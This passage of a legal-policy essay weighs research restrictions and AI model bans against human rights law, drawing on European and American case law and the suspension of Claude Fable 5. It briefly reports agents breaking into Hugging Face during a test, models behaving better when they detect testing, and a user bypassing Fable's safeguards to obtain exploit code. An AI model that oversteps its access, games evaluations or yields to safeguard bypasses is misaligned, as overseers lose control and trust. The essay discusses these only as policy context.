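Article 15(3) of the ICESCR obliges states to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research". Of the two countries that would lead the coalition MIRI proposes, it binds only China. The Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General comment No. 25* (2020) explains that researchers may set their own aims, work with colleagues abroad and withdraw from projects that offend their conscience. They also have, in principle, a right to publish their results.

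A state may limit these freedoms under article 4 if the limit has a basis in law, promotes the general welfare and is compatible with the nature of the right. The committee reads the article as also requiring the least restrictive means and a burden no greater than the benefit. It accepts that rules on the research process may be necessary, for example to protect human subjects, but says any limit on the content of research carries "a strict burden of justification". Requiring developers to test AI agents on isolated machines would be a rule on process, while banning research into cheaper training methods would be a limit on content.

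The committee endorses the precautionary principle, especially for harm that threatens life or is irreversible, but is wary of applying it to research itself. Limits on research must still satisfy article 4, and the committee expects precaution to apply more broadly to the use of results. This distinction assumes that scientists learn something first and other people use it later. In AI the two steps can happen at once, because a laboratory that trains a model to find out what it can do has also built the model. A government could fairly argue that such a training run is closer to an application than to an inquiry.

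The committee's discussion of emerging technology mentions AI mainly in connection with unemployment, discrimination and control over data. The committee calls for global regulation and lists AI-based autonomous weapons among the dangers that states should prevent by treaty, but it doesn't discuss an AI system escaping human control.

The committee's remarks on drug treaties are more useful. Those treaties impede research on substances such as cannabis, and the committee regards such research bans as limitations that must meet the conditions of article 4. It asks states to revise their drug policies regularly, since some of the classifications had little scientific support. A state that banned research under an AI treaty would have to justify the ban in the same way, and could not rely on having signed the treaty.

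Mazibrada, Plozza and Porsdam Mann observe in *Innovating in uncharted terrain* that the effect of this non-binding comment depends on how legitimate people think it is. The judgments of the European Court of Human Rights have more force, though the Court approaches science through freedom of expression.

### Disputed science and outspoken professors

The European Court of Human Rights' *Hertel* judgment of 25 August 1998 concerned claims about microwave ovens. Hans Hertel, a Swiss researcher, had studied eight people who ate microwaved food and thought that changes in their blood might correspond to the beginning of cancer. A magazine with a circulation of about 120,000 printed an extract from his paper and put the Grim Reaper and a microwave oven on its cover. Appliance manufacturers sued. Other scientists called the work worthless, and Hertel's co-author disowned the conclusions. Swiss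 courts banned Hertel from saying that microwaved food endangered health, under threat of a penalty that could include prison.

In Hertel v. Switzerland, the Strasbourg court found a violation of freedom of expression. The court gives states considerable latitude over unfair competition, but less when a person takes part in a debate about public health. It mattered little that Hertel's opinion was a minority one and might have no merit, because certainty was unlikely in that field. The judges held that his freedom to continue his research did not make up for the Swiss courts' ban on stating his conclusions.

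Switzerland then narrowed the order. It now barred Hertel only from telling the general public that science had proved the danger without mentioning that experts disagreed, and from using symbols of death. He complained again, but the European Court of Human Rights rejected his complaint in *Hertel v. Switzerland (dec.)* (2002) because it considered the remaining limit minor.

These rulings would help a researcher whom an AI company sued for calling its model dangerous, but they would be much less help to one whose paper contained accurate findings that others could use to cause harm. At worst, Hertel's article could have cost the manufacturers sales, and they had not shown a measurable loss.

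*Mustafa Erdoğan and Others v. Turkey* (2014) concerned a professor of constitutional law who had written that most of Turkey's constitutional judges did not know the law. Three of the judges won damages totalling about €5,300. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation and said it would carefully scrutinise any restriction on academics' freedom to do research and publish their findings. It extended this freedom to controversial opinions within an academic's field of expertise. A concurring opinion, reproduced on Lexploria, stresses that academic freedom also covers speech outside journals and lecture halls.

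Romainville (2015), in *La liberté académique devant la Cour européenne des droits de l'homme*, credits the judgment with recognising that academic freedom is distinctive, but has reservations. The case concerned criticism of judges, which the court protects strongly whoever makes it, so it offers little guidance on technical papers. In AI, the judgment most clearly protects a computer scientist who tells a newspaper that a research ban is foolish or that a laboratory's tests are careless.

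### Stopping a text before anyone can read it

A research ban usually has to take effect before publication, because a state cannot recall a method once people have downloaded it. *Observer and Guardian v. the United Kingdom*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 1991, concerned *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of the retired British intelligence officer Peter Wright. In July 1986 an English judge temporarily barred two newspapers from publishing Wright's disclosures. The book came out in the United States a year later, but the orders stayed in force until October 1988.

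The Strasbourg court did not rule out prior restraint, but said it required "the most careful scrutiny". It accepted the orders for the first year because nobody yet knew what the book contained, the newspapers could still campaign for an inquiry into the security service, and the orders exempted some material that was already public. It found a violation for the period after the book was published in the United States, because the contents were no longer secret. The government still wanted to deter other officers from writing memoirs, but the court did not consider that reason sufficient. One partly dissenting judge thought that temporary orders were ineffective from the start because information crosses borders so easily.

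An AI agency could therefore ask a court for a temporary order against an unpublished method, but it would have trouble keeping the order in place once the method was on a foreign server. The agency could reply that the harm from an AI method depends on how many people can use it, unlike the harm in *Spycatcher*, which came from losing a secret. That reply has some force if the method is hard to find or needs code that only a few people have, but very little if every large laboratory already uses it.

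Two American cases are closer to AI in subject matter, although they apply the US Constitution and do not bind human rights courts. In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), the government tried to stop a magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The journalist, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and said he had relied on public sources and interviews. But American law treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. Judge Robert Warren did not think the article would let someone build a bomb at home, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country get one sooner. He blocked publication, reasoning that wrongly ruling for the magazine "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

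Six months later a newspaper printed a letter containing much the same information, and the government dropped the case, so no higher court ruled on it. Warren's comparison of the two possible mistakes resembles the argument for suppressing AI research. Both leave out how likely publication is to cause the disaster.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. Officials told him that he needed an export licence, because the United States then classified encryption as a munition. In 1999, in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a federal appeals panel held by two votes to one that the program's source code was protected speech and that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. The panel found that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and did not provide for judicial review. The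 court then withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the rehearing never took place. The faults the panel identified are still a good guide to what a licensing law for AI papers should avoid.

### The bird flu paper that needed an export licence

The closest European precedent for restricting the publication of dangerous knowledge involves research on H5N1 bird flu. In 2011, the virologist Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam told a conference in Malta that his team had made the virus spread through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble those of humans. More than half of the people known to have caught H5N1 had died of it.

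The Dutch government told Fouchier that he needed an export licence before he could send his manuscript to the American journal *Science*. According to a presentation on the website of the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2021), the controversy in the United States had taken the government by surprise, and it saw the licence as the only instrument it had. Scientists protested about censorship. According to The Trench, a disarmament website, Fouchier risked up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000 if he published without a licence. He applied under protest, received the licence in April 2012 and published that June. His employer then challenged the requirement in court.

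European export law exempts "basic scientific research" and information in the public domain. Fouchier argued that he had been trying to understand how H5N1 spreads between mammals, and that his methods were well known. In September 2013 a Dutch district court ruled against him. CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reports that the court considered making the virus airborne "a practical goal" and therefore beyond basic research. The court also held that exceptions to the licensing rules should be narrow and that scientists may not decide for themselves whether their work is basic.

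In mid-2015 the appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling. Since Erasmus had applied for and received a licence, the lower court should not have taken the case. This left no valid judgment on whether the paper was basic research or whether a refusal would have violated Fouchier's freedom of expression.

If another court adopted the district court's reasoning, the exemption would cover very little AI research, because cheaper training is plainly a practical goal. The outcome on appeal also shows that a researcher who obtains a licence may lose the chance to challenge the requirement. If she refuses to apply, she risks prison. A fair licensing law would let her ask a court beforehand whether she needs a licence, and it would apply from the start of a project. The Dutch government acted only when the virus existed and the paper was nearly ready, so publication was all it could still control.

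### Why supporters would restrict research as well as chips

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but think it is necessary because the threefold yearly gain in efficiency would gradually make any limit on computing power ineffective.

They worry more about sudden jumps in efficiency, which might come with no warning, whereas a steady trend would at least give inspectors time to lower the thresholds. They cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 7.2. A cluster of 16 H100 chips would need about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, but after another such jump it could do equivalent work in less than seven months. They also fear that someone will find a different approach to AI that hardly depends on large numbers of chips.

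This is a strong argument that a limit on computing power won't hold for decades by itself. It is less convincing as a reason to suppress any particular paper, because most papers bring small gains or none. If nobody can predict which idea will bring a large gain, drafters could reliably catch it only with a very broad ban, which is the hardest kind to justify.

### Article VIII under the whole test

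Article VIII of the draft divides restricted research into "controlled" work, which states must monitor, and "prohibited" work, which they must prevent. Under paragraph 4, governments must not "assist, encourage, or share" prohibited research, including by funding, supervising, teaching or publishing it. The paragraph is addressed to governments, but a public university may count as part of the state, and the drafters' notes treat each country as responsible for stopping these activities on its territory. A professor who published a prohibited result would therefore probably face a national law against it, and that law would interfere with her rights.

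Preventing a catastrophe is a permitted aim under both Covenants, if the state relies on the rights of others and the general welfare. The definition of restricted research is too vague for a criminal offence, although a national legislature could fix that. The threat is harder to establish, because a state that suppresses a paper must show a "direct and immediate connection" between that paper and the danger, and it cannot do so for a routine improvement in training. A general ban on publishing such improvements therefore fails before a court considers alternatives.

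Other parts of the article are easier to justify. A limit on large experiments restricts expression only indirectly, and it keeps researchers from finding out whether a method works. The ban on training methods designed to evade the thresholds is also much more clearly connected to the danger than a ban on everything that makes training cheaper. But article VIII also covers the design of more efficient AI chips, which would save a great deal of electricity. The drafters argue that efficient chips are easier to hide because they use less power.

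The word "encourage" should be removed because its ordinary meaning covers a newspaper column arguing that the ban is a mistake, which is the kind of political speech that the court protected in Professor Erdoğan's case. A narrower word, such as "commission", would still let a state punish someone who pays for an illegal experiment.

Whether teaching is restricted depends on its content. Article VIII restricts "improvements" to training methods, so a course on the published transformer design appears to remain legal, and after *Spycatcher* a state would struggle to defend any other reading. The drafters also point to American export rules under which showing controlled technology to a foreigner counts as exporting it. A university that used such rules to exclude students from a course by nationality would need separate evidence that nationality is a good guide to risk, since the ICESCR forbids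 discrimination on grounds of national origin.

### Research that makes AI safer

The most serious objection to the ban is that it would stop work that reduces the danger. Safety research and capabilities research often use the same methods, such as training a model on people's judgments of its answers. Researchers developed this technique partly to make AI systems do what people want, but it also made them much more useful. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of an ordinary model with more than 100 times as many parameters. Under article VIII, the technique could count as an improvement that would "significantly increase model capabilities".

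Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the halt's restrictions once researchers have a record, over many years, of solving problems in aligning AI with human intentions. If the ban on research slows that work, it also delays its own end. A court assessing proportionality would then have to weigh decades of lost research against a danger that the ban had prolonged.

Supporters can answer that much safety research does not need more capable models, since researchers can study how existing models work internally or why they deceive users. The technical body could also put overlapping work in the controlled category, where it may continue under monitoring. But article VIII does not explicitly protect safety research, although it expressly permits medical diagnosis and climate modelling. A national law should add an exemption for safety research, with a deadline for decisions and a panel that includes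 safety researchers. Claims to the exemption would need checking, because companies would start describing their projects as safety research.

### Four ways to handle a dangerous result

A total ban on a subject has at least three milder alternatives.

| Measure | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Total ban on a subject | Work with hardly any peaceful or protective use | Stops safety research, and gives discoverers a reason to hide what they find |
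| Review before publication | A short list of topics on which reviewers can recognise danger | Delays many harmless papers |
| Delayed publication | Flaws that somebody can repair in the meantime | Achieves little if no repair is possible |
| Secure handling of specified results | A few methods with a measured, large effect | Leaks, and favours those who have access |

Reviewing every AI paper before publication would be disproportionate to the danger. The NeurIPS conference alone received more than 20,000 submissions in 2025, and such a rule would have delayed nearly all of them so that officials could look for a handful of dangerous ones. Reviewing only papers on a few listed topics is easier to defend. The agency should have a fixed period, such as 30 days, after which the author may publish unless a judge has agreed to block publication at the agency's request. This puts the burden on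 the state and avoids most of the faults of the licensing scheme in Bernstein's case.

Delaying publication is a suitable restriction when research describes a method for breaking an AI model's safeguards. Security researchers commonly give a software company about 90 days to repair a flaw before they describe it publicly, and an AI developer could use the same period to retrain its model. An algorithm that makes training cheaper leaves the developer no flaw to repair, so delay would help only if the state used the time, for example to find computing clusters that the algorithm had made dangerous.

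Under secure handling, the author reports a result but gives the details only to people who need them. In December 2011 an American advisory board recommended publishing the bird flu research without the methods, but it changed its mind the following March, partly because nobody had a workable way to share the details with the right scientists. An AI agency would have to set up such a system in advance. American patent law offers a partial model, since the government may order an inventor to keep an invention secret. In peacetime the order lasts a year unless the government renews it, and the inventor can claim compensation. A law on AI should also ensure that the researcher receives credit for her work, as the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights asks of contractual limits on publication.

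Article IX of the draft already requires states to set up secure channels for reporting accidental discoveries. A court would ask why those channels, together with the limits on training, are not enough for deliberate research too. The best answer is that secrets leak, and a leaked algorithm could keep spreading indefinitely. But discoveries could also leak under a ban, and the risk may be greater because people who make a discovery illegally have a strong reason to conceal it. If they could report it without punishment, they might tell the state in time for it to act.

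For most AI research, the least restrictive workable combination seems to be a limit on large experiments, a duty to report results with a large measured effect, and secure handling of the few results that a judge agrees are dangerous. Bans would cover a whole subject only when it has few harmless uses, as with research on helping training runs evade inspection.

### Interviews, auditors and informants

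Article IX suggests that American and Chinese officials check whether researchers are obeying the rules by interviewing people who have worked on restricted subjects or now work on related ones. States would also monitor where these people work, and the two countries could place auditors in high-risk organisations.

An interviewer may ask researchers what they have run, for whom and on which machines, but may not demand to know their beliefs or ideas, because freedom of thought includes a right not to reveal one's thoughts. The most dangerous algorithm might exist only in someone's head, so this leaves a gap in verification that no safeguard can lawfully close.

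If the researcher might face prosecution, her answers need protection too. In *Saunders v. the United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights found a businessman's trial unfair because prosecutors had used answers that inspectors had compelled him to give. An AI agency can make interviews compulsory to locate a project, or use the answers as evidence against the person who gave them, but it should not plan to do both.

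For a Chinese dissident working in Amsterdam, an interview with Chinese officials could endanger relatives at home. Under the draft, the researcher's own government "may" oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. A Dutch law would need to make Dutch supervision compulsory and let her ask for different interviewers.

Whether a restriction is proportionate depends partly on how many people it covers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, while about 70,000 people attend the main conferences. Interviewing several hundred people once a year is a limited measure, but tracking 70,000 careers would mostly cover people who will never make a dangerous discovery. A less restrictive method has worked with weapons scientists. From 1994, an international centre in Moscow paid former Soviet weapons scientists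 to do peaceful research so that they had less reason to sell their knowledge. The drafters mention this method as a complement to penalties, and a court might ask why a state had not tried it first.

Whistleblower protection under article X mostly strengthens human rights. It forbids retaliation, cancels confidentiality agreements that would stop people from reporting violations, and offers asylum to those in danger. European law already protects some disclosures of this kind. In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found that Luxembourg had violated an accounting firm employee's freedom of expression by fining him €1,000 for leaking tax documents to a journalist.

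The drafters' notes also suggest paying informants. Combining payments with anonymous reporting could encourage people to denounce a rival or a disliked colleague. Article X protects only informants who act in good faith and provide credible information, but does not give the accused researcher a right to see the allegation and answer it. National law should add that right and require officials to find some independent support for an anonymous tip before they search a laboratory.

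## Assessing bans on AI models

A government with careful rules for research may still decide that some AI models should not exist or should not reach the public. People use the word "ban" for at least four measures, which affect different people in different ways.

### Four measures and what each takes away

| Measure | Who loses what | What people keep |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidding a training run | The developer loses the model it would have built; researchers lose an experiment | Every existing model |
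| Forbidding the release of weights | The developer cannot publish them; outsiders cannot inspect the model, adapt it or run it on their own machines | Access through the developer's servers, if it offers any |
| Withdrawing a model from the market | The developer loses sales; customers lose a service they may have built products on | Rival models, and any copies they have already downloaded |
| Blocking public access | Users in one country lose a source of information, sometimes along with unrelated services | Access for everyone abroad |

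A government needs separate evidence for each measure. For example, if safeguards are easy to remove from published weights, that is a reason to forbid publishing the weights, but not to stop a company from offering the model through its own servers. The available evidence also changes over time. Before a training run, the government has to rely on predictions, but when it withdraws a model from sale, it can cite what the model has done.

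### Whether model weights are expression

Article 19 of the ICCPR covers "information and ideas of all kinds", in speech, writing, print, art or any other medium. A model's weights are a file of numbers, which is information in the ordinary sense. Developers publish them partly so that other researchers can study how the model works. The European Court of Human Rights also reads freedom of expression broadly. In 1990 it applied article 10 of the European Convention to a Swiss company that wanted to receive Soviet television through a satellite dish.

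The case against treating model weights as expression is that nobody wrote them and hardly anyone reads them. People download weights to run them, whereas a programmer could read the encryption code in Bernstein's case. American law has not settled the point either. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says that giving someone access to weights probably counts as releasing a technology. But it also reports that a company suing the government has argued that an AI model and its answers are "informational materials", which American sanctions law protects.

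Publishing weights seems best understood as expression, since article 19 makes no exception for useful information. The weights' use as a tool matters when the state justifies the restriction, because it must show a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat. This is easier to show for weights than for a paper. Someone who downloads a model that can carry out a cyberattack could start one the same evening, while the reader of a paper has to build something first. A government can therefore concede that weights are expression without making a restriction much harder to justify.

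### The user's right to receive information

Article 19 protects the right to seek information, so a user has a claim under it whatever the legal status of the model's weights. A tenant who asks a chatbot about an eviction notice, for example, is seeking information.

The closest cases concern blocked websites. In *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012), a Turkish court had ordered one website blocked for insulting the memory of Atatürk, the founder of the republic. The telecommunications authority said it could do this only by blocking all of Google Sites, which hosted the site, and the court agreed. Ahmet Yıldırım, who published his academic work on Google Sites, lost access to his own website. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of freedom of expression. Turkish law did not authorise blocking an entire service, and the Turkish judges had not checked whether a narrower measure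 would work or considered the "significant collateral effect" on other people.

In *Vladimir Kharitonov v. Russia* (2020), the Russian authorities had blocked the numerical internet address of a website of folk stories about cannabis. This also blocked many other websites that shared the address, including Vladimir Kharitonov's news site about electronic publishing. A Slovak organisation told the court that Russia was blocking about 6.5 million internet resources in June 2017, 97% of them only because of accidental connections to targeted sites. The court held that a block must strictly target the illegal content and have no excessive effects, whatever method the state uses. It also criticised Russian law for not requiring officials to assess those effects beforehand.

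Most of what a general-purpose AI model produces is lawful, so blocking the whole model because of some harmful answers has a large collateral effect. But a model writes each answer on request, so a state cannot list and block the harmful ones as it can with web pages. The nearest equivalent is an order to refuse a category of requests, such as help with designing pathogens. A state that wants to block the whole model should be able to show that such restrictions fail, and that the failures are dangerous enough to justify cutting off people who use the model lawfully.

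*Engels v. Russia* (2020) concerned a website owner who had to remove information about tools for bypassing internet filters. The European Court of Human Rights treated such tools as neutral and compared the ban to restricting printers and photocopiers because people can use them to copy extremist material. The comparison only partly helps AI users who challenge a ban, because an AI model, unlike a printer, can help its user work out what to produce.

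Users are not always affected enough by a ban to bring a human rights complaint. In 2014 the European Court of Human Rights rejected a complaint by Yaman Akdeniz, a Turkish law professor, about the blocking of music websites, because he could listen to music elsewhere. He and two other academics succeeded the following year in *Cengiz and Others v. Turkey*, about the blocking of YouTube, which had no real equivalent for their work. A person who loses one AI model but can still use several similar ones is in a position closer to that of Akdeniz in the music case. Users have an even weaker complaint about a ban on future training, because they keep every model they already have.

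### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the United States in effect withdrew two AI models from the market. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the country, could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the department's letter did not explain the security concern. The company understood that someone had found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards.

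The order would have trouble passing the legality test. The regulation cited in the order concerns military-intelligence uses by a limited set of countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered all foreign nationals, as the Harvard Law Review essay explains. It is also doubtful that answering a user's questions "exports" a model, because the user never sees its weights or code. The department sent the letter privately and without warning, so nobody could have foreseen the restriction by reading a published rule.

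The evidence of necessity is disputed. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*, Amazon researchers got Fable to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* that Anthropic then trained a filter, which it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, and that the department lifted the controls, with access returning from 1 July. If the 99% figure is right, an order to repair the filter within a few days might have been enough. The government could answer that it had to act while the repair was under way, and that the controls were brief, lasting less than three weeks. It would find it harder to justify restricting only foreigners.

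Americans also lost access, although the order did not cover them. Russia argued similarly in Kharitonov's case that private internet companies had carried out the block, but the European Court of Human Rights held the state responsible for the collateral effects. The court's rulings do not bind the United States, though its reasoning fits here because a company that cannot tell foreigners from citizens can obey such an order only by shutting out both.

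S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. He added that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the government's voluntary scheme for showing it new models. A developer that joins the scheme after hearing this has reason to doubt that it is voluntary. Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if it does so through a clear and fair statutory process.

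### European powers over models

The European Union's AI Act provides for such a process. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to use article 93 to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may talk to the provider first and accept binding commitments to reduce the risk.

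The weak point in Article 93 of the EU AI Act is its test for withdrawing a model. The European Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but it can request a withdrawal, which is more drastic, whenever that is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission could fix this by publishing the criteria it will use. It can't use this power to forbid a training run, because the Act exempts research and development that takes place before a model reaches the market.

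The Council of Europe's convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024. Article 16(4) requires each party to assess the need for a moratorium or ban on certain uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The article does not require parties to impose either, and it concerns uses of AI, so it is a poor basis for banning a model as such. A government could cite it to show that European states regard bans as a legitimate option, but would still need a national law to impose a ban.

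States have also blocked AI services under older laws. In July 2025 a court in Ankara used an amended version of the law from Yıldırım's case to block about fifty posts by xAI's chatbot Grok, some of which insulted President Erdoğan. The order was narrow enough to avoid most of the collateral damage in that case, but its aim was doubtful because the Strasbourg court had ruled in 2021 that Turkey may not give its president special protection against insult. Italy's data protection authority went further in March 2023, ordering OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, which made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy. It let the service return four weeks later, after OpenAI had given users more information and control. An order is much easier to defend as necessary if it specifies what the company must fix and ends once the company has fixed it.

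### What a company can claim for a banned model

Large losses from a ban on an AI model do not by themselves give a company a strong property claim. Britain banned almost all handguns after a man shot dead sixteen children and their teacher at a school in Dunblane, Scotland, in March 1996. A gun distributor complained about its losses in *Ian Edgar (Liverpool) Limited v. the United Kingdom* (2000), but the European Court of Human Rights declared the complaint inadmissible. It held that future income is a possession only once it has been earned or there is an enforceable claim to it. The court treated the rest of the complaint as concerning a control on the use of property, for which states have a wide margin of appreciation, and considered the ban proportionate.

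In *Denimark Limited and Others v. the United Kingdom*, the owner of a shooting range put its lost profits at £188,000 a year, and a dealer said his trade had fallen by 95%. The state paid for guns but not for lost business. By early 1999, about 1,500 dealers had received some £22 million, according to *Findlater v. the United Kingdom*. The court also rejected these complaints.

Most of an AI company's market value depends on future profits, so a ban could destroy that value without taking a possession in the legal sense. The company has a better claim for finished weights and for chips it can no longer use. A state that followed the British example would pay some compensation for the weights and chips but none for the lost business.

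The handgun cases are also useful to a government because the court did not insist on the mildest effective measure. The official inquiry into the shooting had preferred to let owners keep their handguns if they disabled them between uses, but Parliament went further and banned handguns. However, the ban followed an actual massacre, and everyone agreed on what handguns do. Owning a handgun also did not involve publishing or seeking information, so the cases do not resolve a claim by a researcher or user who relies on freedom of expression.

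### The training limit of 10^24 FLOP

The training limit in the MIRI draft is easy to understand and has a permitted aim, but it covers far more models than have been shown to be dangerous. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so the limit would have prohibited both. Their developers published the weights in 2025. OpenAI reported that even a copy of gpt-oss-120B deliberately retrained for biology and hacking stayed below the "high" level in OpenAI's risk framework. OpenAI was testing its own product, but a state would still need some evidence to counter this result.

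The limit would also apply to Apertus, an open model that Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025. They trained it on more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh, which few companies have a commercial reason to serve. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens (fragments of text). Its training took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, under the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token.

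Projects that use 10^24 FLOP are no longer confined to the richest companies. H100 chips running at half their theoretical 8-bit speed need roughly 280,000 chip-hours to perform that much computation, which costs between $560,000 and $840,000 at two to three dollars per chip-hour. The limit therefore forbids projects that a university department could pay for with a large grant.

Scher and colleagues answer that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous and that setting the limit too high could be disastrous. They also cite a threefold yearly gain in efficiency. At that rate, a developer at the end of 2026 needs only about 4 × 10^23 FLOP to match DeepSeek-R1, and by the end of 2030, 10^24 FLOP would achieve what takes about 8 × 10^25 today. The fact that the 2025 models were harmless is therefore weak evidence about what the limit would allow or prevent in a few years.

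That reasoning supports a limit that falls over time better than one that starts at 10^24 FLOP. For example, a limit of 10^26 FLOP that fell by two-thirds each year would reach 10^24 in a little over four years. It would permit a run as large as Apertus's for more than two years, and by then an equally capable model should need only a fraction of the computation. MIRI would object that training at 10^26 may already be too dangerous and that efficiency could suddenly improve faster than the limit falls. MIRI may be right, but a state that relied on these objections would have to produce evidence for them and explain why it could not let developers train between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP under a licence, with inspectors present.

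The outcome might depend on who complained. A company that complained to the European Court of Human Rights about idle chips would probably lose, because the handgun cases give the state so much latitude. The Swiss researchers would have a stronger case under the right to science in the ICESCR, which requires the least restrictive means. On the evidence available in late 2026, an absolute ban at 10^24 FLOP would probably fail that requirement, while compulsory testing above that threshold would probably meet it. The draft's possible exceptions for uses such as medicine would help, but only if an independent body had to grant them on published criteria.

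### A ban that depends on failed safety tests

A state could instead ban the release or further training of a model only if the model failed specified safety tests. On OpenAI's results, gpt-oss-120B would have passed such a test for biology and hacking. This ban is much better targeted, and it lets a developer comply by fixing the fault.

Some tests come too late. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a rule about release would not have prevented the attack. A law can reduce this problem by requiring tests on isolated machines at fixed points during training, such as each time the total computation triples. If the model failed, the developer would have to stop training and show that it had corrected the problem before continuing.

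A model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would elsewhere. MIRI considers this kind of testing inadequate for superintelligence because nobody knows how to verify the aims of a system smarter than the people testing it. That objection grows stronger as models become more capable, but it is much less persuasive for models the size of DeepSeek-R1, which researchers can study at length and switch off.

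The dispute over Fable 5 shows that the pass mark also has to be clear. The government was concerned that the model could find software flaws after a user bypassed its safeguards, while Anthropic held that other models offered the same abilities without any bypass. A law should therefore state whether the test measures everything a model can do or only what it adds to models already available. Measuring only what a model adds fits the necessity test better, because banning one model achieves little if an attacker can do the same with another. But this approach needs a fixed baseline, since otherwise each new model could be slightly more dangerous than the last and still pass.

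### The call to prohibit superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was strong public support for development and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. Tens of thousands of people signed, according to Scher and colleagues. The statement is a political demand and should not be judged as a draft law, but a legislature might want to turn it into one.

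A ban on building superintelligence would be much narrower than the MIRI limit. Only a few companies say they are trying to build it, so the ban would not affect Apertus or nearly all universities. But because nobody has built such a system, a criminal law would have to rely on a measurable substitute, such as computation or test results, and would then again cover harmless models.

The conditions for lifting the ban are harder to reconcile with human rights law. A consensus requirement could give a minority of scientists a lasting veto, and the ban might prevent the experiments that would produce agreement. The requirement also shifts the burden of proof from the state to the ban's opponents, who would have to convince almost everyone.

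No human rights treaty lists a technology's unpopularity as a permitted aim for restricting rights. A legislature may properly ask what risks voters are willing to accept, and people who would bear the danger have a strong claim to be heard. But if scientists agreed that a system was safe and the public simply disliked it, the state could no longer justify the ban by the danger.

Both conditions would work better as part of a renewal procedure. For example, the ban could lapse every two years unless an independent scientific panel found that the danger remained and parliament voted to continue it. That would still give scientists and the public a say.

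### Mistakes that are hard to reverse

The strongest argument for acting before release is that a state cannot recall published weights. Fable 5 ran on servers that Anthropic controlled, so the company could disable it the day it received the letter. If thousands of people had already downloaded the weights, the same order would have cut off law-abiding customers and left everyone else with a working copy. The European Commission would face this difficulty if it tried to withdraw an open-weight model.

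A short delay before publication is much easier to justify than a ban afterwards. A developer could offer a model through its own servers for six months while outsiders tested it, and publish the weights if the testers found nothing serious. The delay slows researchers down, but the state can end it at any time. The case for a delay is much weaker when equally capable weights are already public, because withholding one more set prevents very little.

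Bans can also outlast their reasons. The criminal case that led Turkey to block Google Sites ended in March 2011 because the authorities could not identify the accused. Under Turkish law the block should then have lapsed automatically, but in April 2012 Yıldırım told the European Court of Human Rights that he still could not open his website. An expiry date is safer for an AI ban than a rule that officials must remember to apply.

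Some losses outlast a ban, such as the bankruptcy of a start-up. The state can avoid adding to these losses by ordering the developer to lock a banned model's weights in secure storage instead of deleting them. Stored weights could be stolen, so deletion might be justified for a model that had repeatedly escaped control. In other cases, keeping the weights would let the developer restore the model if the ban turned out to be a mistake, and would let safety researchers study it under supervision during the ban.

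## Dealing with threats and controls that cross borders

A German inspector might open the files of a Brazilian who rents chips in Frankfurt, and an accident at a laboratory in California could kill people in Lisbon. Human rights treaties do not protect everyone a state affects. Article 1 of the European Convention limits states' duties to people "within their jurisdiction", and article 2 of the ICCPR has a similar limit. A court decides whether it is dealing with someone within the state's jurisdiction before it asks whether a measure is lawful or necessary, so a person abroad can lose without any judge considering those questions.

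### Customers abroad whose computing a state monitors

In *Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights heard complaints from an American in Florida and an Italian in Berlin who believed that GCHQ had intercepted their communications. A British tribunal had refused to examine their complaints because they lived abroad. The court disagreed, holding that the interference took place in Britain, where officials intercepted, searched and examined the messages. Similarly, a state that searches a house interferes with the owner's privacy even if the owner is abroad. The court found that Britain had violated both men's right to private life.

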